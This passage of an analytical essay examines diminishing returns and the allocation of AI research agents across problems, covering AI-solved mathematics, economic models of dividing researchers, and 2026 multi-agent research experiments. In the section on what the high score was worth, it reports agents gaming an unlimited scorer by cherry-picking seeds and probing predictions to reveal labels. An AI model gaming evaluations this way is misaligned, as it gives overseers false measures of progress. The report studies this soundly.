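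Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of successes can exaggerate the trend. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". But selective reporting can't explain why no AI system had solved problems of this importance before. AI systems had been taking the easiest problems first, which were often ones hardly anyone had bothered to try. As the models improved, they could solve more important problems, and the value of the marginal problem rose.

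This fits Cunningham and Shetty's expectation that each generation of models brings a jump in progress followed by diminishing returns. Returns to running more copies of one model can fall quickly while returns to the whole field stay high, as long as better models keep arriving. Tao's three failed sweeps show how returns can fall between generations.

### Solutions that open and close problems

Most of the problems that AI solved in 2026 were decades old, so stronger models explain more of the renewal than new problems do. But some solutions do seem to lead to others. After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

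Results in the October release also built on one another. One paper settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and its argument needs two other results from the release. Four papers use the result about prime numbers that took extra computing. That result is a good example of recombination, because its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

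A single technique can also help solve very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart.

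But a solution can also eliminate other open problems. The result about prime numbers had ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they might lie. Mathematicians could have spent years extending it, but Alpöge proved the whole hypothesis about six weeks later. The local smoothing proof likewise removed three famous problems from the list at once.

Another result in OpenAI's October announcement had the opposite effect. It refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Computer scientists had used that assumption to argue that many existing algorithms were close to the best possible, so looking for faster ones may now be worthwhile again.

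Nobody has counted how many worthwhile problems the solutions of 2026 opened and how many they closed. If they closed more than they opened, AI systems are mainly drawing on a backlog that mathematicians built over generations. That backlog is still large, since about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried remain unsolved. Tao suggested in March that mathematicians should put much more effort into creating broad classes of problems for AI to explore. A laboratory could assign some copies of its AI to that job, although posing a good problem takes a kind of judgement that these sweeps did not test.

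Using the new ideas takes work too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 722 October papers could do many new things with them. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. This is the limit Weitzman predicted, where there are more potential ideas than people can turn into usable knowledge. It may matter less to AI systems, which can read far faster and have already built on some of one another's results.

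### The fall in pretraining loss

A renewed supply of problems is harder to exploit in AI research than in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment. The best recent evidence on whether progress has slowed comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. It gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code.

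In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

Depletion alone would also have slowed progress, because the same research effort would have reduced the loss by less and less as the easy improvements ran out and nothing replaced them. Progress accelerated instead, so something more than made up for any depletion, whether new ideas, more capable AI researchers or a much larger effort.

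We can't tell from the loss record how much of this acceleration came from having more researchers. If we treat the fall in loss as the rate of progress in the idea production function and assume for simplicity that β is zero, then seven times as many researchers would explain a sevenfold acceleration when λ is 1, but it would take 49 times as many when λ is 0.5. The acceleration could also have happened with no additional researchers, if the existing ones got better tools or found one exceptionally good method, as Brunborg did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

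These causes are also likely to occur together. A company that trains a better model can use it as a more capable researcher, run more copies of it and give them more chips within the same few months. To isolate the effect of the number of researchers, a company would have to vary the number of copies of one model while keeping the problems and the chips for experiments the same.

OpenAI said in its post that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty had guessed in April that pretraining would be among the harder parts of AI development for agents to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expected agents to do better on prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply.

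## How to divide researchers among problems

A laboratory can have many good problems and still waste its copies by assigning too many to the same ones. From outside, this looks like a shortage of good problems, because in both cases the last copies assigned add little. For decades, economists and philosophers have studied how to divide researchers among problems, but they have mostly considered human scientists, who compete for patents, prizes and credit.

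### The equal-marginal-gain rule

The basic rule is to add each researcher where the expected gain is largest, whether on a new problem or as another attempt at an old one. Suppose that problem A is worth 10, problem B is worth 6, and each attempt at either has an independent 0.3 chance of success. By the formula for repeated attempts, each further attempt at a problem adds 0.7 times as much as the one before:

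| Attempt | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Second | 2.10 | 1.26 |
| Third | 1.47 | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 1.03 | 0.62 |

A planner with four agents picks the four largest gains in the table, which puts three agents on A and one on B, for an expected total of 8.4. A fifth agent would go to B. With many agents, this rule means the last agent on each problem adds about the same amount, since otherwise moving an agent to another problem would raise the total.

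The agents might instead choose their own problems, with everyone working on a problem sharing the credit for it equally. If all four choose A, their expected total is 7.6, or 1.9 each. An agent who moved to B would expect 1.8, so nobody moves, even though the move would raise the expected total to 8.4. The fourth agent on A adds only 1.03 to the total, and the rest of its 1.9 comes out of its colleagues' shares.

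Anyone measuring the returns to extra agents could easily misread this. A fourth agent adds 1.47 if a planner assigns the agents, but only 1.03 if they choose for themselves. Dividing the last agent's gain by the average gain, as in the ranked-list model, gives a λ of 0.70 with the planner and 0.54 without. The agents and problems are the same in both cases, and a first attempt at B is still available.

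Copies that share blind spots should spread out more. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the model is able to solve any given problem, and each attempt at a solvable problem succeeds half the time. One attempt still has a 0.3 chance of success, but a second adds only half as much as the first. The best division is then two agents on each problem, with an expected value of 7.2, compared with 5.6 for four agents on A.

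### Buying several prototypes

One of the earliest studies of such choices, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), concerned aircraft. Nelson advised the US Air Force to run parallel projects when it wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) recounts a worked example from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper.

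In the example, a prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good, and tests of the prototype show whether it is. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and continue with a good one if there is one. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

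| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs, even though the Air Force will use only one design. The third is worth buying only because it saves time.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With at most three prototypes, this would cost only $80.4 million but take 65.7 months. This is better than building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. The more valuable the finished product, the stronger the case for working in parallel. Plans can also combine the two methods. For projects that each have a 5 percent chance of success, Scherer calculated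 the cheapest way to reach a 95 percent chance within six periods. It starts with 6 projects and, as long as none succeeds, increases the number to 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17.

Nelson's example assumes that designs succeed or fail independently and that a prototype reveals which kind it is.

The Manhattan Project is a famous case of hedging. American officials initially backed five ways of producing the explosive material for atomic bombs, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later because the method had proved intractable.

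### Working for credit

Philosophers approached the question differently, asking whether scientists who each choose sensibly will divide their work sensibly as a community. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists seeking the structure of a very important molecule. Everyone agrees that taking X-ray photographs is more likely to reveal it than building models by guesswork, so every chemist uses X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

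Kitcher gives the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it as:

chance of success = p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

best n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

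Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. The best division puts 53 or 54 chemists on the better method and gives an 89 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if all 100 use the better method.

Chemists who care only about winning a prize do almost as well. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize, some chemists will leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer competitors. In the example, 68 settle on the better method, and the chance of success falls by less than one percentage point.

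Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. In another of Kitcher's formulas, if a method needs ten people to reach its full potential, one person achieves about 3 percent of it and five achieve half. A researcher who switches to such a method alone accomplishes almost nothing, so a large community can get stuck on the popular one. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. The basic rule must also allow for assigning whole groups, because adding researchers one at a time would never start a project that requires ten. All of Kitcher's models assume that scientists know each method's chances of success.

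In Kitcher's story, only the first to succeed wins the prize. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this custom as a way to divide researchers among programmes for society's benefit. The custom works best when a second success adds little, because the reward then roughly matches what society gains.

Economists are less favourable to competition. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study many problems at once, with a value z for each and a probability P(m) that m researchers solve it. A planner and a group of competitors equalise different quantities across problems:

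planner: z · P′(m)

competitors: z · P(m) / m

P′(m) is the extra chance of success from one more researcher, while P(m)/m is the average chance per researcher. The average is higher than the extra chance, usually by a larger factor on crowded problems, so competitors crowd into the most attractive or "hot" lines of research and neglect the rest. A line may be hot because it is easy rather than important, so the same mechanism can draw too many people to small, quick results.

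Competition causes no loss if P(m) has a constant elasticity, because the average chance per researcher then exceeds the chance that one more researcher adds by the same factor on every problem. The elasticity can't stay constant as m grows indefinitely, because the probability can't exceed 1. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's standard patent-race model, a planner would produce at most about 20 percent more than competitors when problem values follow a Pareto distribution. For the two earlier Pareto lists, the formula gives 15 percent when the exponent is 2 and 8 percent when it is 4.

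Hopenhayn and Squintani expect much larger losses over time, because competitors solve the best problems too soon. In their example, two researchers face two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. In a single round, a planner is indifferent between splitting them and putting both on the better problem, because both options have an expected value of 1.5. With a second round, splitting them first is slightly better, at 2.55 in total compared with 2.50, because both can work on the better problem in the second round if it is still unsolved. Competitors both choose the better problem in the first round anyway, because each expects 1.25 from joining the other there and only 0.90 from working alone on the lesser one.

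Stronger patents wouldn't help, because the trouble is that nobody owns a problem before someone solves it. Hopenhayn and Squintani find this trouble even when they assume that innovators receive the full value of what they discover and that everyone knows what each problem is worth.

Sharing a prize divides researchers better than having everyone follow the most promising method regardless of what others do, but worse than a well-informed planner would. Kitcher seems to praise competition because he makes the first comparison, and Hopenhayn and Squintani seem to condemn it because they make the second.

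Changing the credit for each problem can also change how researchers divide among them. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* shows that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. In the two-problem example, raising the credit for B from 6 to 7 would lead the agents to choose the planner's division by themselves, because an agent alone on B would expect 2.1, more than the 1.9 available to a fourth agent on A.

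### Neglected lines of research

Besides crowding, low expected profit can lead researchers to neglect a good line of research. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2010) considers research on technologies that have no market yet, such as electric cars when almost everyone drove petrol cars. By the time people want the technology, someone else will probably have improved on the inventor's version. Acemoglu assumes that patents prevent copying but don't require later improvers to pay the original inventor, so the inventor earns nothing from work that society goes on using.

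Suppose the future technology has a 50 percent chance of replacing the current one next period, someone else has an 80 percent chance of improving on the inventor's work by then, and each improvement raises quality by 20 percent. If the chance of an invention is the square root of the share of time spent on it, an inventor looking for profit spends less than 1 percent of the time on the future technology, while a planner would choose about 12 percent. Acemoglu's partial remedy is a varied population of researchers, which identical copies of an AI researcher wouldn't provide. In a varied population, some researchers will work on neglected technologies because they have unusual skills or tastes, or are more optimistic about the market.

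Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, finds a similar bias even when all scientists pursue knowledge, know one another's results and never duplicate work. Each chooses the project with the highest expected value. This is usually a slight variation on a successful study, because the average new field is disappointing. But scientists can abandon a bad field after one project and stay in a good one for years.

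Suppose that a variation on existing work is always worth 3, while projects in a new field are either all worth 4 or all worth 0, with equal odds. The first project in the new field is worth 2 on average, 1 less than a variation. Each later scientist then has a 50 percent chance of producing 4 instead of 3, an average gain of 0.5. Opening the field is worthwhile for society if at least three scientists will follow, but a scientist concerned only with the next project will never do it. New fields have a further advantage in Mandler's model because they can branch, so if one line of follow-up work fails, another may succeed.

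### One laboratory in charge

Much of this trouble disappears when one laboratory directs all the copies and cares only about their combined output. It can order one of the four agents to work on B, even though that would have meant less credit for the agent. It can move ten copies at once to a method that needs ten. It can also open a new field at a loss, because the copies that benefit later belong to the same laboratory. For copies of equal ability, the basic rule gives the best division as long as each further attempt at a problem adds less than the one before.

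The laboratory could accidentally recreate the old incentive problems. If it trained or selected copies by the value of their individual results, they would have the same incentives as Mandler's scientists and prefer safe variations. If it divided a fixed reward among the copies that worked on a successful problem, too many would work on A.

Acemoglu's problem only partly goes away. A laboratory benefits from its own later improvements, but not from those of a competitor that builds on its work. If it expects to fall behind before a technology becomes useful, it still has little reason to start working on that technology early.

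A single director also brings a new risk that every researcher will follow the same wrong estimates. When thousands of scientists choose for themselves, some will ignore a mistaken consensus. Kitcher's example is continental drift, which a few geologists continued to defend in the 1920s and 1930s, when its prospects looked poor. A laboratory that assigns every copy using one list of estimates has no such minority unless it deliberately creates one.

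### Exploring and exploiting

Even a laboratory with full control over its copies doesn't know in advance which problems they can solve. In the two-problem example the planner knows that the chance is 0.3, but a real laboratory has to find out by trying. It exploits its current knowledge by sending copies where the estimated gain is highest, and explores by sending some elsewhere to improve the estimates. The basic rule still applies, but the gain from an attempt has to include what later copies can do with the information.

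Exploration is more attractive with more copies, because a test takes the same resources but more copies can use the result. In the example with new fields, a laboratory with three copies waiting to follow would find a test barely worthwhile, while one with a thousand would expect to gain 500 by giving up 1. However, the laboratory has to wait for the test result before starting the other copies, because if all thousand start at once, none can learn from the others.

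Zollman (2007) showed how a group can stop exploring too early. In Zollman's simulations, researchers choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works half the time, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. It is slightly better, working 50.1 percent of the time. In each round, everyone tests the treatment they currently favour, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Groups in which everyone shares results with everyone else agree faster than groups with less contact, but they settle on the worse treatment more often. A run of bad luck with the new treatment can discourage the whole group at the same time, and if nobody uses it, nobody gathers the evidence that could correct the mistake.

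But the effect depends on how difficult the question is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with different parameters. For six researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, it compared full sharing with a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours. The ring was right only about 2 percentage points more often when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and there was effectively no difference from 53 percent upwards. The ring's advantage grew when each round produced less data. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing communication is generally bad advice, because it slows learning and there are better ways to encourage exploration. Across models, however, groups do better if their members hold different opinions for a while.

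Identical copies would do badly here because they would all start with the same belief. Zollman's six researchers start with random beliefs. If those beliefs are spread evenly, the chance that all six initially favour the old treatment is 1 in 64. Six identical copies would all favour it half the time, and since none would then test the new treatment, they would never discover their mistake.

A laboratory can prevent this by ordering some copies to keep testing the new treatment whatever they believe. It can then share every result without losing the variety it needs. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes other ways to keep a team's solutions varied for a time, either by widening the search or by slowing the spread of solutions. OpenAI similarly let groups of agents work separately on the Navier–Stokes problem before passing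 insights between them.

A bigger budget doesn't guarantee more exploration. In Banchio and Carnehl's *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (2026), a researcher divides resources between considering new ideas and mastering technical methods, and makes a discovery only if one of the ideas fits one of the methods. Ideas and methods are substitutes, because a researcher who knows more methods is more likely to make any given idea work. A researcher with more money will always master more methods but may consider fewer ideas. If ideas become cheaper, for instance because of generative AI, researchers who focus on methods explore more, but those who focus on ideas come to rely more on methods. The model treats all discoveries as equally valuable, so it doesn't show whether the neglected ideas were the best ones.

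### Rival laboratories

Each laboratory may divide its own copies perfectly among problems and still repeat a competitor's work. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many scientific problems, and many of the possible ways to attack them, are public knowledge. Rival laboratories that rank problems the same way will therefore start on the same ones.

Suppose two laboratories have four copies each and both face problems A and B. If neither knows what the other is doing, each puts three copies on A and one on B, and their expected total is 11.9. A planner in charge of all eight copies would put five on A and three on B, for an expected total of 12.3. Eight agents working independently for shared credit would also end up with six on A and two on B.

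Two laboratories that know each other's plans can avoid this loss even if they compete for credit. If they split the credit for each problem according to the number of copies each puts on it, one laboratory can put three copies on A and the other can put two, and neither gains by changing its plan. Together, their plans match the planner's division. With only two competitors, a laboratory that crowds a problem takes much of the credit from its own copies, so it has a reason to hold back. The waste in this example therefore comes from secrecy rather than from competition itself, and it is small, about 3 percent. Eight copies produce 12.3, less than twice the 8.4 that four produce, mostly because there are only two problems.

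The example leaves out the intermediate steps. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that competitors often go through the same steps and keep the results secret. Two AI laboratories might both write the same testing software and run the same failed experiments before either has anything to announce. In the model in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016), sharing partial progress is necessary for research to be efficient on a large scale, and often sufficient. But sharing gives away an advantage, so rewards have to compensate for it, and making them proportional to each contribution helps. A single laboratory needs no such rewards, because it can give all its copies access to the same records.

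Some repetition between laboratories is useful. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that uncertainty justifies some duplication, though competition may produce too much. An attempt by a rival's model may also add more than another attempt by the same model, to the extent that the two models miss different things.

One argument for secrecy comes from Mandler, who shows that scientists are more willing to open new fields if they can hide their results for several projects, because they can then do the best follow-up work themselves before anyone else joins in. This argument is weaker for a laboratory with thousands of copies of an AI researcher, which could do much of the follow-up work soon after the first success, even if it published the result immediately.

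## Experiments on assigning AI agents to research directions

A laboratory that controls all its AI copies can assign them to different parts of a field. Researchers at Anthropic tested this approach twice in 2026. In a spring experiment, agents given different starting directions did much better than agents given none, but in a larger study published in August, the directions made no detectable difference.

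### Nine agents and one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's labels, many of which are wrong, and still outperform the weaker model. People will face a similar difficulty if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

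The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is 60 percent, the student is 75 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the score is 0.75.

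Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, gives two examples. One agent was told to use tools for examining a model's inner workings, and another was told to consider giving some training examples more weight.

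A second team of nine agents started without directions and scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. Giving each agent a vague direction therefore seems to have added at least 0.28, which is more than the human researchers scored after a week of tuning.

Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the ideas were. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as filtering the training data or combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices at each stage:

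entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine families give an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine agents in one family give zero. If six work on one family and the other three on one each, the entropy is 1.45 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions as its agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced. The work of the team with directions stayed varied, even though its members could read all of each other's results. This supports the view that a laboratory can keep its copies' work varied without restricting communication.

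But the comparison involved only one team of each kind. Agents in a team build on one another's findings, so one lucky discovery can raise all their scores, and one misleading result can misdirect them all. Each team is therefore closer to one observation than to nine, and a repeat of the experiment might show a much smaller gap.

### What the high score was worth

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them exploited this. They trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. They also changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but with unlimited scoring, even agents that don't cheat will tend to find methods that suit one particular test.

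Wen and colleagues therefore tried two leading methods on new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at checking computer code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were poor for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects them accordingly. It improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they drew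 out the larger model's preferences too crudely. One method's failure is weak evidence about the others, but it is a reason to be careful about treating 0.97 as a measure of useful progress.

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas in advance and gave these to the agents instead of vague directions. The agents did much worse. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded good but failed in practice, after the agents had already committed to them. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they often ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before running a full experiment. The researchers did not confirm these findings at full scale.

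### Ten problems with five agents each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

The agents began with a survey of earlier research that other agents had written. They then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result on a forum, where a leaderboard ranked every method. The score combined three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

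On most problems, the agents converged on one type of training. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour good answers over bad ones. In each case the agents were following the dominant approach in the literature. On two problems, however, they switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it worked better.

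Chen and colleagues found no relation between the diversity of the agents' ideas and how well the agents did. Across the ten problems, diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score so far kept rising. This is a weak test, because the best score so far can never fall. It also doesn't show how a more diverse team would have performed on the same problem.

In a better test, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. Thirty runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

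On one problem, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), the researchers also tried giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea. They ran seven such teams, seven whose agents all started from the same human idea, and seven with no human ideas. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the margin of error.

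The five different starting ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. But this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3 for all three kinds of team. Because the variety didn't last, the experiment can't show whether lasting variety would have helped.

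### Forcing novelty and removing the forum

Two further runs forced the agents to be original. Before an agent could train a model, another AI model had to rate its proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The filter raised the novelty rating of the winning method from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. On the tests whose scores the agents were trying to improve, the more novel methods did better than the usual ones for sycophancy and equally well for power seeking.

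Results differed in an independent audit, in which an AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The original method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the original method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely improved on the untrained model. Because each problem had only one run, these results show only that agents can produce unusual ideas when they have to, and that some of those ideas work.

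Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system for the sycophancy problem. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent normally. The drop is consistent with agents avoiding repeated work by reading one another's results. But each setup in this comparison was run only once, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this. Agents with the literature survey but no internet access closed 29.4 percent of the gap, more than agents with both, probably by chance.

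In the same audit, searching for a higher score beyond the middle of the leaderboard added little safety. For deception, an untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer. The method in the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winner only to 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. Chen and colleagues point out that small models may have little room for further improvement, and they audited only four methods for each of these two problems.

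### Why the two studies might disagree

Chance may explain much of the difference. The spring result comes from one team with directions and one without, while the August comparison had seven teams of each kind. The August result is therefore more reliable, but only for the one problem and one small model it covers.

The spring directions were also vaguer than the human ideas in August. They were suggestions that left each agent free to find something that worked, while the August ideas were detailed proposals that agents had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. An early trial by the spring team suggests that vague directions work better, but the detailed ideas in that trial came from Claude rather than humans, and nobody has tried vague directions in the August setup.

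The August agents may also have had stronger reasons to converge. They started each attempt in a fresh session by reading a ranking of every method, and their instructions allowed them to abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. But the spring agents shared results too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Convergence may have done less harm in August because a good standard method already existed. When one approach is clearly more promising than the rest, even an ideal planner would assign most copies to it. In spring the best known methods scored only 0.23, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches. The August agents also used a newer model, which may have been better at recognizing when to change approach.

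Nobody has tested these explanations directly. An experiment could test them by giving several teams vague directions, detailed directions or none, and using the same model on both sets of problems. It should also require some teams to keep to their directions. If a team's members all drift to the same method within a few attempts, their results can't show the value of using different methods.

### Competing for grants

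A laboratory can let its agents propose work and fund the best proposals instead of assigning directions. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has involved some 10,000 AI researchers. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who write the proposals. Each investigator who wins a grant directs about a hundred agents.

A human "mayor" starts each round by sending a call for proposals to laboratories of their choice. The call sets a topic, a budget and a time limit. Every principal investigator in those laboratories submits either a proposal or a written explanation of why the work isn't worth doing.

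Three AI judges then score each proposal separately. One considers whether the method can support the claim, another whether the work justifies the resources it would use, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-scoring proposals receive computing power until the call's budget runs out. The NIH funds medical research in a similar way, but here the designers can change the judges or the mix of applicants whenever they like. They have made some investigators "mavericks", who propose risky work, others "followers", who extend existing results, and others "skeptics", who check those results.

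The mayor's first call was for better ways to pretrain language models and did not specify a method. After reading the literature, the laboratories converged on growing models, or building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch. One laboratory reported that this gave the same quality with about 30 percent less compute. Others tested the claim and did not all agree.

The agents' own tastes may not fully explain this convergence, because the mayor based each later call on the laboratories' earlier papers, and the calls narrowed as the work did. When a later call named no topic, some laboratories proposed work unrelated to growing models. The concentration also led to a needed check that a count of topics would treat as duplication. Early results depended on whether training the small model was counted as part of training the large one, so a laboratory that had taken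 no part in that work rebuilt the whole experiment to settle the question. It found an advantage more than twice as large as the earlier one, even with the small model's training fully counted.

The judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower out of 100 than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals are scarce or this judge is too harsh. Rescoring the same proposals with a more lenient judge would help show which is true.

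A more practical difficulty is the number of proposals agents can produce. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. Human scientists limit the number they write because each takes weeks of work, whereas an agent can write one at very little cost. Reviewers then have to find the good ones among many more, and scoring errors are more likely to put some at the top. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number from each laboratory, or rejecting weak ones before full review, but they haven't yet tested these remedies.

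They also have not compared the system, at equal computing power, with a central planner or with agents who choose for themselves. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced newer and better findings than 16 independent agents on the same budget. That is encouraging, but a team of 16 does not need most of the mechanisms that 10,000 researchers need.

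### Giving agents different roles

Members of a team can also differ in how they work instead of what they work on. In the system built for *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a leader agent gives each researcher a role, consisting of an orientation, some background knowledge and a set of procedures. The researchers then all work on the same task.

The leader can also send a well-supported finding to every agent that might use it, but send an unsolved difficulty to only one other agent, so that the whole team doesn't start pursuing the same uncertain explanation. Agents can still look up one another's records.

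Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of four agents, whose job was to speed up programs that run on AI chips. The table gives the running time of the final programs in milliseconds. GPT-5.6 Luna failed on the third task under every arrangement.

| AI model and task | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, task 1 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 2 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
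| GPT-6 Astra, task 3 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 4 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 1 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 2 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 4 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone helped in five cases and hurt in two, both with Luna. Sharing combined with roles was best in all seven. Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement only once per case, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. But if the three arrangements were equally good, a particular one would be best in all seven cases by chance only about once in 2,200 experiments.

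It is less clear why the combination worked. No team had roles without sharing, and nobody measured how varied the agents' ideas were. The roles also gave the agents knowledge and procedures, so the agents may have done better because they were better informed rather than because they explored different things.

### Choosing the next experiment

Spreading agents across research directions is more valuable if someone can tell which directions are worth pursuing. In Anthropic's spring experiment, people supplied the directions. A laboratory running thousands of copies of an AI agent would probably want AI to choose many of them, but recent tests of research taste give conflicting evidence of how well it could.

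*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments for a given research problem. It used eight new tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts tried the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

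The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

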